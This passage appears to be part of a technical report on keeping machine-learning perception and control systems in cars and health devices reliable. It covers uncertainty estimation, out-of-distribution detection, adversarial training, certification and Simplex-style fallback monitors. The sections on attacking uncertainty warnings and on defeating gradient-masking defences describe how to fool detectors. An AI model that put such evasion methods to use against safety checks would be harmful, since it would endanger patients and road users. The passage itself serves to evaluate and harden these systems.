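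Glucose readings and camera images arrive in sequence, so each resembles the one before. By itself this does little harm. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) shows that mild dependence lowers the guaranteed rate only slightly, and calls distribution shift the true problem. Adaptive conformal inference responds by changing the error target after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

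Here errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working target by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. A lower target makes the next sets larger. Nine successes offset one miss, so the long-run error rate stays near 10%.

This suits a glucose forecaster, because the true value is available half an hour later, but not a watch that screens for AF, because it rarely gets feedback on whether it was right. The adjustment also always comes after the miss. If an unforeseen shift arrives at a particular moment, the prediction set for that moment can be almost certain to miss the true value, according to *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026). For example, if a person with diabetes suddenly runs for a bus, the predicted glucose range could be far too high, yet the long-run average miss rate would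 hardly change.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. Most methods calculate one of these quantities and raise a warning when it is too high:

- Score: 1 − the highest softmax probability, or a similar measure of the network's output.
- Distance: ‖g(x) − c‖², where g(x) is a list of features that a network calculates from the input and c is the centre of those features for the training data.
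- Reconstruction: ‖x − r(x)‖², where r is a network that compresses the input and rebuilds it. Trained on familiar inputs, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

Score methods need little computation, but softmax divides a total of 1 among only the classes the network was trained on. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a lidar network labels an armchair in the street as road. Distance methods fail if the network never learned to calculate the features that would reveal the armchair. Reconstruction is slow in a car because the software may have to label the scene, generate a new image from the labels and compare it with the original.

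Researchers often summarise such detectors by the AUC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. But *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) stresses that a detector in use works at a single threshold. Any familiar input that scores above it causes a false alarm. A more practical measure is the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

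Shoeb and colleagues collected these false-alarm rates, given as shares of pixels, for camera images of obstacles that belong to none of a network's 19 classes. The SegmentMeIfYouCan images include night and snow scenes, while the LostAndFound images look more like the training data.

| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 50.3% | 35.6% |
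| Ensemble | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Density of features | 46.4% | 10.4% |
| Reconstruction of the image | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| RbA (flags pixels that no known class claims) | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| LR (likelihood ratio) | 0.2% | 100% |

Ensembles did worse than plain softmax, perhaps because their score was total uncertainty, which is also high for familiar but ambiguous pixels. RbA and LR, which were trained on street scenes with unrelated objects pasted in, did very well on one test and much worse on the other. LR's rate of 100% means that it could catch 95% of the obstacle pixels only by flagging every pixel. A carmaker that had seen only the first column would have badly misjudged LR. Both tests count only pixels on the road, so they leave out false alarms elsewhere in the scene.

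On lidar data, Li and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 58% for an ensemble and 82% for Monte Carlo dropout. Their own method, trained on artificial bumps in the road surface, had a rate of 3.3%, which still means 3,300 false alarms in a scan with 100,000 ordinary points. When they grouped the flagged points into objects, the method recovered only about 26% of the unknown objects.

In heart traces, detectors recognise noise much more easily than an unfamiliar disease. Ibrahim and colleagues left one group of heart diseases at a time out of the training data and tested whether detectors could pick it out. The best AUC for each group ranged from 0.71 to 0.81, compared with 0.99 for unusable noise. They don't give false-alarm rates, but if the scores for familiar and unfamiliar recordings follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.81 means that catching 95% of the unfamiliar diseases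 would also flag about 66% of the familiar recordings. Under the same assumption, catching 95% of the noise would flag about 5% of them.

Even so, their filter increased by 15 to 19 percentage points the share of recordings that were either diagnosed correctly or justifiably rejected. They chose the thresholds afterwards using the test data, so a real device would probably gain less.

### Misread without a warning

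A network can be wrong about an input without detecting anything unusual in it. For example, five networks trained on the same images may all label a person with a handcart as background, and an ensemble that relies on disagreement between them to signal uncertainty then gives no warning. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) calls a prediction from a wearable's pulse signal incomplete without a stated uncertainty, but that uncertainty can also be wrong.

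In *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained two atrial fibrillation detectors on wrist recordings from 34 heart patients, then tested them on simulated 25-second signals with realistic disturbances. One detector was a convolutional network that read the raw signal, and the other was a small network that received measures of pulse irregularity and signal quality. Both used conformal prediction with a 10% error target. The researchers counted a signal as uncertain if its prediction set contained both answers or neither.

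When the sensor shifted on the skin for 12 seconds, the convolutional network's sensitivity fell from 92% to 40%. Yet the network marked only 6% of these signals as uncertain, compared with 3% of clean ones. Half of the signals contained AF, so it must have missed at least about 48% of the AF signals without warning. The smaller network dropped from 94% to 63% sensitivity but marked 34% of the signals as uncertain, probably because signal quality was one of its inputs.

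The developers had calibrated both detectors on clean signals only, so the guarantee didn't cover the disturbed ones. With only two possible answers, an empty set means that the probability of AF is close to 50%. Sološenko and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the signal differs from the calibration data, but a strange signal that gets a probability of 2% produces a confident "no AF".

### Attacks on the warning

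An attacker can target the warning as well as the answer. If s(x) is the warning score, the attack on the network becomes

max L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · s(x + δ), over all allowed δ

where λ sets the balance between causing an error and avoiding detection. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks of this kind against ten published detectors of adversarial examples, and got past all ten. High confidence is no reassurance either, as one of Han and colleagues' altered heart traces showed.

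Galil and El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that an attacker can alter a network's confidence without changing any of its answers, so that its wrong answers get higher confidence than its right ones. Conformal prediction offers no guarantee here, because inputs chosen by an attacker are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. These experiments used image files, and nobody appears to have tried them on a car or a health device in use.

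An attacker can probably raise the warning score more easily than lower it. Adding enough noise can make a device reject good readings, which makes the device less available without causing any wrong answers.

### Too many alarms

A detector that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags 1% of them gives a false alarm every ten seconds on average. People soon stop paying attention to such frequent false alarms. Hospitals already have this problem with conventional monitors. In 2014, Drew and colleagues reported that 89% of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they reviewed in intensive care were false.

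Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, counted alarms over time, a more useful measure for driving than a share of pixels. Their monitor uses the internal signals of a driving network to predict whether the network's planned path will come within a metre of another road user. It ranked dangerous plans better than ensembles or dropout did. It caught 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the driving network, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. The test data covered only about 50 minutes, too little to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour, and even that rate might be too high if each false alarm made the car brake hard.

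Waiting for several suspicious images in a row reduces false alarms but delays true ones. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between the average delay and the average time between false alarms. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels another 15 metres for each second the warning is delayed. How much that matters depends on what the car does after a warning.

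### People who get no reading

A health device can withhold a result when a recording is too uncertain to classify. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* pooled several studies and found that 15% of watch ECGs were inconclusive. Some were inconclusive because of noise, others because the heart rate was above a fixed limit. The Apple Watch algorithm gives no reading above 150 beats per minute, Samsung's stops at 120 and Withings' at 100. Someone with AF and a heart rate of 110 could get an answer from the Apple or Samsung watch but not from the Withings, however often they tried.

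AF often makes the heart beat fast, so these limits exclude some of the people the device is meant to find. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* (Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings that patients sent in after treatment for AF. The watch left 342 of the 1,093 ECGs (31%) unclassified. Of the 119 it labelled only as "high heart rate", 68 (57%) showed AF. Patients were more likely to send in AF and unclassified recordings, so both percentages are probably higher than they would be among all the ECGs patients made.

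In another group of treated patients, *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation* reports that only 185 of 3,604 home ECGs (5%) were inconclusive. However, a quarter of the participants had inconclusive results in about 11% or more of their recordings.

As in the BASEL study, a device looks better when researchers leave these recordings out. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* describes another study, in which the Withings ScanWatch's sensitivity rose from 77.0% to 96.3% when researchers excluded recordings that the software had labelled "noise" or "other".

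Specialists can often read a recording that the device cannot. *Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning* cites a test in which an ECG strap for the Apple Watch could not read 57 of 169 recordings. Heart-rhythm specialists read those 57 with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 80%. Most people, however, would take such a recording to a family doctor. In *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, 196 primary care physicians recognised 74.2% of the atrial fibrillation recordings, and a wrong automatic label raised the odds of a misreading about 32-fold. When a device's confidence is low, giving no result may therefore be safer than guessing, provided that somebody looks at the recording.

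When a watch sends alerts automatically, there may be nobody to review an uncertain answer. Sološenko and colleagues recommend that the watch suppress the alert in such cases. In their simulations, this removed 6% to 12% of the convolutional network's false alarms and 36% to 64% of the smaller network's. But a person with atrial fibrillation whose readings always produce uncertain answers would never get an alert.

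## Can training or proof make a network resist bad inputs?

If a watch withholds every uncertain reading, some people get no reading at all. Classifying those recordings correctly would be better, so developers try to prepare networks for noise, fog and attacks before release. Most methods change the training, but a few aim to prove mathematically that no change to the input up to a certain size can alter the network's answer.

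### Changing the training data

In data augmentation, developers make altered copies of training examples and keep the labels. They may flip or crop an image, change its colours, or erase a random rectangle so that the network learns to recognise partly hidden objects. Developers have to know which alterations leave the label correct. Mirroring an image of a pedestrian does, but mirroring a "turn left" sign reverses its meaning, and stretching a heart trace in time changes the heart rate it shows.

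Augmentation clearly improves scores on artificial corruptions. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), Siedel, Regmi and colleagues added computer-generated pictures to the training data and repainted them in the styles of other images. Their networks correctly classified 93.5% of corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 50.9% on TinyImageNet, a harder test with 200 classes. The repainted pictures helped even though they were less realistic by a standard measure.

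These gains are less certain to extend to shifts nobody anticipated. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on one kind of image noise outperformed people on it but did very badly on another kind. In 2020 Taori and colleagues compared 204 networks and found that robustness to artificial corruptions carried over little, if at all, to natural shifts such as newly collected photographs. Training on larger and more varied data helped more often.

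Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They trained over 100,000 models with 26 methods and tested them on distribution shifts, both singly and in combination (for example, an unfamiliar setting with a misleading cue). A model that improved on one shift tended to improve on others, and simple data augmentations did best overall. However, combined shifts usually did more harm than single ones, and a self-driving car faces several at once in situations such as driving through an unfamiliar city at dusk.

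Domain generalisation trains a network on data from several sources and tries to make it rely on what they have in common. In one standard test, the network learns from three of four kinds of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and then has to classify images of the fourth kind. A carmaker could do the same with data from four cities. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported in 2020 that ordinary training, carefully tuned, did at least as well on average as the specialised algorithms, which fits Jeon and colleagues' result for simple methods.

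Developers can generate missing examples of rare scenes, such as people pushing handcarts at dusk, but someone has to think of those scenes first. According to Houben and colleagues, a core challenge is making networks trained on synthetic data work on real data. The obstacle detectors trained on pasted-in objects had this kind of trouble on one of their two tests.

Active learning is a way to choose which recordings people should label, since a fleet collects far more than anyone can check. The usual method runs an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout on unlabelled data and sends the most uncertain cases to a person. According to Houben and colleagues, this significantly improved image classifiers, but most studies were academic and had not shown that the method suits real data collection. Like uncertainty warnings, it also misses cases that the network gets confidently wrong.

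### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's:

min over w of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

For each training picture, software first searches, usually by projected gradient descent, for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the network's weights w to lower the loss on that altered picture. Each search step needs its own forward and backward pass, so training with ten steps takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

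The unit with 1,000 inputs shows why this also reduces accuracy. Changing every input by 0.01 lowered its total by 1.0. If the unit used only 50 of the inputs, with the same weights, the same change would lower its total by just 0.05. But it would lose whatever the other 950 inputs contributed on ordinary pictures, and Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment suggests that such faint patterns contribute a lot.

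*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drawback in 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks trained to resist attacks. The table lists the model with the highest accuracy under attack in each test. The newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024.

| Test | Largest change to each pixel value | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Best ordinary network, without attack |
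|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The best ordinary networks usually have a different design from robust ones. Compared with ordinary networks of the same design, the robust ones were on average about 8 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet. In a car, the lower accuracy would affect every trip, while the robustness would help only during an attack.

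More computing may not close the gap. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues projected that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90%. Human accuracy on the altered pictures is also near 90%, because some of them no longer look like their label.

Adversarial training makes networks resist the changes they were trained on, but not necessarily others. Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019, for a simple classification task, that resisting one type of change can conflict with resisting another. Yin and colleagues found the same year that adversarial training helped with noise and blur but made networks worse in fog and low contrast, which is more worrying for driving. The training teaches networks to ignore fine detail and rely on broad areas of light and dark, which fog alters.

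### Defences that only hid the gradient

A defence can also look strong because the test was weak. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. They found that seven worked mainly by hiding the gradient from the attacker, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training held up.

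Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, because a slightly larger change can push a pixel over a rounding boundary. To find them, the attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass but leaves it out of the backward pass, which gives a usable gradient. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

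Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020, even though most of the developers had tried to test their defence with attacks adapted to it. Poor practice also continued, with Shafique and colleagues still listing gradient masking as a countermeasure in 2021.

Evaluators now assume that the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a set of checks for whether an attack is working properly. An attack that takes many small steps should work better than one that takes a single large step, and an attack that can change the image without limit should succeed every time. If either check fails, the attack is probably faulty.

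AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), its developers retested more than 50 defended models with it and found that the published figures often overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, restricts defences that rely on randomness or on solving an optimisation problem for each input, and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks. RobustBench's figures are therefore much more trustworthy than those of the early defences, but a new attack could still lower them.

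### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, gives a guarantee that no future attack can overturn. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise of strength σ to each, and returns the network's most frequent answer. If the most likely answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the answer can't change within a distance of

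R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

The guarantee works because moving the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. This overlap keeps p₁ from falling below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. At d = 0.32 this lower limit reaches 50%. For a linear classifier that gets 10% of noisy copies wrong, Ford and colleagues' formula gives the same distance to the nearest error. With smoothing, the nearest error is at least that far away for any network.

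The software can only estimate the probabilities from samples. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, p₁ is at least 93% with 99.9% confidence, and the largest radius the software can certify is 0.375. Certifying a radius of 0.95 takes about 100,000 copies. At 40 milliseconds a run, the first certificate takes four seconds and the second takes more than an hour, so a car could not calculate either between two camera images.

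The method could also work for a network that predicts low blood sugar from 24 glucose readings. With noise of 20 mg/dL and the same probabilities, the radius is about 26 mg/dL. That covers an error of 25 mg/dL in one reading or 5 mg/dL in all of them. An attack that adds 60 mg/dL to every reading is far outside the radius.

### Calculating every possible output

Formal verification checks whether any input in a given set can produce a forbidden output. Bound propagation does this by tracking the range of values each unit can take. Suppose an input x can lie between 0 and 1, two hidden units a and b both copy it, and the output a − b + 0.3 must stay positive. The output is always 0.3, but if the software treats a and b as separate ranges from 0 to 1, it can conclude only that the output lies between −0.7 and 1.3.

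Branch and bound splits the input range and recomputes the output bounds for each part. Splitting it into halves gives a lower bound of −0.2, which is still inconclusive, but splitting it into quarters gives 0.05, which proves the property. Better tools express each unit's limits as linear formulas in x, so a and b cancel and no splitting is needed.

Solver-based methods turn the network into a list of constraints. Most units output max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum, so each unit gets a yes-or-no variable for whether z is positive. The solver then searches for an input and a set of variable values that satisfy the constraints but violate the property. If none exist, the property holds. Tran and Xiang note in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (2020) that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast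 in every case.

Verification can check more than resistance to attacks. In 2020 Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton used ranges to test whether glucose forecasters always predict lower glucose when the insulin dose rises. For a network that will choose insulin doses, this property matters more than proven resistance to pixel changes of any size. Networks with standard training forecast accurately but broke this rule. The researchers then built networks that obeyed it, with little loss of accuracy.

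### What tools could verify by 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the current range of networks and properties.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Acceptable advice across ranges of five measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
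| Traffic sign classifiers with mostly one-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label under small changes to each pixel |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label under small changes to each pixel |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | Same label when one, some or all pixels change |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It scored points on every set of networks, including VGG-16, but some of those points may have come from counterexamples rather than proofs. A deliberately simple tool settled 1,551 questions, so nearly half were fairly easy. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108.

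Verification tools have bugs too. The competition organisers recorded one wrong answer or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for the fourth-placed tool. They hope eventually to require proofs that separate software can check.

Training a network to be easy to verify also lowers its accuracy more than adversarial training does. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network trained this way that was right on 57.2% of unaltered pictures and provably right on 35.5% for changes up to 8/255. The best network in Bunzel's comparison scored 93.6% and 75.3%, but nobody has proved the second figure. Across six such networks, the winning tool failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

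### Why a pixel radius says little about fog

A typical photograph for a network like VGG-16 has 150,528 pixel values. If the change is spread evenly, a certified radius of 0.32 lets each value change by 0.0008, about a fifth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. A light haze that shifts every value by 0.05 moves the image a distance of 19, about 60 times the certified radius. A 20-by-20-pixel sticker that changes each value it covers by 0.5 moves the image 17.

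A much larger radius wouldn't solve the problem, because an attacker allowed a distance of 17 could also paint over a small, distant pedestrian, and the label should then change. Fog makes a large change in a few directions, which a certificate for tiny changes in every direction doesn't cover.

Researchers can instead define the set of inputs by its physical cause. One set in the competition covers the images a camera would record as it moves, but only by tiny amounts, such as 0.01 millimetres forwards or back, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. Vibration from the engine or the road moves a car's camera further than that.

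### Verifying the whole loop

A proof about a network's output does not show what the car or the patient's body will do next. Closed-loop verification starts with a range of physical states, such as glucose from 100 to 120 mg/dL. It calculates every dose the network could choose, uses equations for the body to find every glucose level that could follow, and repeats this for each time step. If the range never falls to 70 mg/dL, the system is safe for the period checked, provided the equations are right.

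Small overestimates compound with each step. With a reading every five minutes, six hours takes 72 steps. If each step makes the range 1% too wide, the final range is about twice as wide as it should be. At 5% per step, it is more than 30 times as wide as it should be, which is too wide to prove anything.

Another approach is to find a safety certificate, a function that marks some states as safe. The tool has to prove that no marked state is dangerous and that the system only moves from marked states to other marked states. Errors don't build up because the proof doesn't follow the system through a chain of steps. The competition included such certificates for simple control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. These tasks are closer in size to an insulin controller than to a car's perception system.

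Proof is harder for systems that use cameras, because no equation gives the camera image for each position of the car. For a taxiing aircraft, researchers trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, then joined it to the controller. The combined network has only four inputs, which makes verification practical. But a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a generator trained on clear days may not produce images with fog.

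The main weakness of proofs for health devices is the equations they rely on. For example, a proof that assumes a patient always responds to insulin in the same way no longer applies during illness or exercise, when that response changes.

### Smaller networks

Developers often prune or quantise a network to fit it into a small device. Pruning removes weights or whole units that contribute little. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, often 8 instead of 32. Either method changes the calculation, so a proof that the original network resists bad inputs doesn't cover the smaller one.

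The evidence on how pruning and quantisation affect robustness is mixed. Hooker and colleagues reported in 2019 that pruned networks kept almost the same average accuracy but did much worse on unusual images. Diffenderfer and colleagues found in 2021 that some pruning methods made networks more robust to corruptions. Shafique and colleagues explain that pruning can also remove a backdoor, because the attacker often hides it in units that ordinary inputs barely activate. Lin and colleagues showed in 2019 that the rounding in quantisation can erase a very small adversarial change, but that a larger one can grow from layer to layer and leave the network more vulnerable than it was before quantisation.

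Developers compress networks anyway because compression can make them smaller and faster. *An intelligent assistive driving solution based on smartphone for power wheelchair mobility* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype wheelchair controller that uses a 40-layer network to turn phone camera images into the commands left, right, forward and stop. Converting the network to a phone format and quantising it cut its size from 51.4 to 6.5 megabytes and its time per image on the phone's main processor from 410 to 55 milliseconds. Accuracy stayed at 99.87%. On the phone's AI chip, however, the version without quantisation was faster, at 35 milliseconds against 57.

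The test pictures came from different buildings than the training pictures, which makes the accuracy more convincing. But there were only about 2,000 test pictures, so 99.87% accuracy means two or three errors. At 25 images a second, the same error rate would produce a wrong command about every 30 seconds. The researchers tried the system on a mobile robot in a 20-metre corridor, at up to 0.7 metres per second. The robot stopped for a rubbish bin, a person crossing and a flight of stairs.

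*Robustness and Dependability of Deep Learning Models for Real-World Applications*, a dissertation that covers the same wheelchair system, lists quantisation and distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one) as ways to resist possible attacks. Its abstract gives no figures for this, and Carlini and Wagner broke a well-known distillation defence in 2016. The wheelchair experiments included no attacks, so the smaller network's unchanged accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't show whether it would resist one.

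## Can the whole system stay safe when the network is wrong?

Neither training nor proof has produced a pedestrian detector that never misses, so engineers also design the rest of the system to cope with misses. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to try new control software on machines they could not risk crashing. A capable but unproven controller runs the machine most of the time. A runtime monitor watches the machine's state, and a simpler fallback controller takes over if that state becomes too dangerous. The proof only has to cover the monitor and the fallback, which can be small enough to analyse, so the capable controller can be a deep network of any size.

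### Switching while there is still room to brake

The fallback has to take over while it can still prevent the accident. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), its fallback brakes at 6 m/s², and half a second passes between the decision to switch and the start of braking. The switch must come at least this far before an obstacle:

d = v·t + v²/2a = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/12 ≈ 10 + 33 = 43 m

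At 40 metres the car hasn't hit anything, but the fallback can no longer stop it in time, and it would still be doing 6.3 metres per second (23 km/h) on impact. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls it a common error to confuse the safe states with the smaller set of states from which the fallback can recover.

Delays and poor grip make the stopping distance longer. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the car needs 77 metres to stop. A monitor that checks ten times a second has to add 2 metres, because the car moves that far between checks. Late computations add more. *Know the Unknowns*, by Zhu, Li and colleagues, describes controllers that tolerate at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive runs. If three checks in a row may be late, the monitor has to add another 6 metres.

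Always assuming the wet-road distance would make the car brake needlessly on dry roads. The calculation also works only if the obstacle has been detected. If the monitor gets its list of obstacles from the same network that missed the pedestrian, it will let the car drive on.

### Limits on insulin

An insulin pump can't undo a dose, so its fallback also has to act early. In the simple model used earlier, where one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, a rule that keeps glucose above 70 is

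dose ≤ (glucose − 70)/50 − insulin still active

"Insulin still active" here means insulin beyond the background supply that the body needs. At 120 mg/dL with 0.4 units active, the largest permitted dose is 0.6 units, whatever the network outputs. A cap on single doses would not be enough, because a faulty network that gave 0.3 units every five minutes would deliver 3.6 units in an hour, enough to lower glucose by 180 mg/dL.

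Suspending an insulin pump is like braking a car, but it takes effect slowly. If someone at 120 mg/dL has 1.5 units of insulin still active, their glucose is heading for 45. Withholding an hour's background insulin, say 0.8 units, would eventually leave it 40 mg/dL higher, but much of that effect could come after the low. The person may also need to eat sugar, which they can do only if they are awake.

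Suspending insulin still helps reduce low blood sugar. In a 2013 trial with 247 people, Bergenstal and colleagues tested pumps that stopped insulin for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell to a set threshold, a simple rule that needed no network. Night-time lows, measured by depth and duration together, were about 38% smaller than with pumps that lacked this feature.

Meals complicate the cap, since a large meal can require six units of insulin or more. Most systems rely on the user to announce the meal and then permit a larger dose. If a network detected meals and raised the cap by itself, its false detections would weaken the protection. In Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues' trial, about one in six detections was false.

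### A pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two working examples that each split one computer chip into two isolated parts. One part runs the network on Linux, a large operating system with more openings for an attacker. The other part reads the safety-critical sensors, runs the monitor and the fallback, and controls the motors; the network can only send it suggestions.

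In the simpler machine, a motorised arm had to keep a pole upright. A network with 769 adjustable numbers controlled the arm, with a classical controller as its fallback. The monitor combined the angles and speeds, x, into one index, xᵀPx. While the index was below 1, the classical controller should have been able to recover the pole. The monitor switched to that controller when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. When somebody pushed the pole hard, the network made things worse, the monitor switched to the classical controller, and that controller steadied the pole.

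To strictly guarantee safety, the monitor would have to predict the next state, because one bad command could tip the pole too far to recover before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because the computer had little time left for it. The slowest of 10,000 measured control cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. They say that their index is conservative and that the problem never occurred in their tests, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that it can't occur.

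The other machine was a rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor. Its monitor used lidar distances to define three zones around the rover. The fallback limited speed to 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle was in the outer zone and 1 metre per second when one was in the middle zone, and stopped the rover when one was in the innermost. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within one lidar cycle, or 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the limits slowed the rover near the walls, and it reached the end without a collision.

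The corridor was about two metres wide, so the researchers kept the side zones small to avoid constant false stops. They gave no failure rate over many runs, and the rover's network didn't have to recognise anything as varied as a pedestrian. The network's inputs were the same three lidar distances that the monitor used. This design would stop a wrong command from the network, but a wrong lidar distance could cause errors in both the network and the monitor at once.

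### Checks around larger models

Waymo's cars have a checking layer with a similar purpose. Waymo says it checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks paths that risk a collision. Waymo also describes the layer as AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning. These techniques may help it judge complicated traffic, but they make it more complex than a classical Simplex monitor, which is easy to verify because it is simple.

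In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose surrounding foundation models (large, general-purpose networks such as vision-language models) with explicit interfaces and checks. The paper is a research agenda, and they have not tested the full design.

Under the proposal, a perception network that reports "pedestrian" would also have to state where and for how long the report is valid, how uncertain it is, and in what conditions it should hold. If the conditions no longer held, the network would have to report "unknown". Other software would then work with objects and distances instead of pixels, and a Simplex layer would decide whether the model's plan may go ahead. This layer could reject a single action, which Zheng and colleagues call shielding, or hand control to the fallback.

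They describe this as separating capability from authority, which seems right for models that nobody can verify. The hard part is translating pixels into objects. If a network confidently reports an empty road, every later check can work correctly and still allow a collision. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into these descriptions. They also note that a monitor can't check some safety properties in real time because they depend on the future or on things no sensor measures.

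### Two channels that fail together

Adding a second, separate way to detect the pedestrian should help with wrong perception. If each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss the same one only once in a million. Engineers can rarely assume independence, though. Suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both. Then

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

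With p = 1/1,000 and β = 5%, both channels fail together about 51 times in a million. Nearly all of those failures come from the shared cause, so a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help.

Channels can also fail together without sharing any fault, because some scenes are hard for all of them. Suppose 0.2% of scenes are hard, and each of two channels misses half the pedestrians in those scenes and none elsewhere. Each channel still fails once in 1,000 cases overall. But even if their misses within the hard scenes are independent, both fail in 0.2% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05% of cases, or 500 in a million.

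Conventional software has the same problem. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program, each written by a different programmer from the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Two networks trained on the same images are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because any gap in the images, such as a shortage of handcarts, affects both. A different design or different starting weights won't supply the missing examples. Separate data helps more, but two companies that both collect data in sunny cities can still end up with the same gaps. Using different types of sensor removes some shared causes of error, such as glare, but not all. If people label lidar data by looking at the matching camera images, anyone they overlook in the images could go unlabeled in both training sets.

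The rule for combining the channels also affects which errors the car makes. If the car brakes when either channel detects an obstacle, it misses fewer pedestrians but brakes for the false alarms of both. Requiring both channels to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. With three independent channels and a majority vote, the system is wrong only when at least two channels are wrong, which happens about three times in a million if each channel's error probability is p = 1/1,000.

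### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

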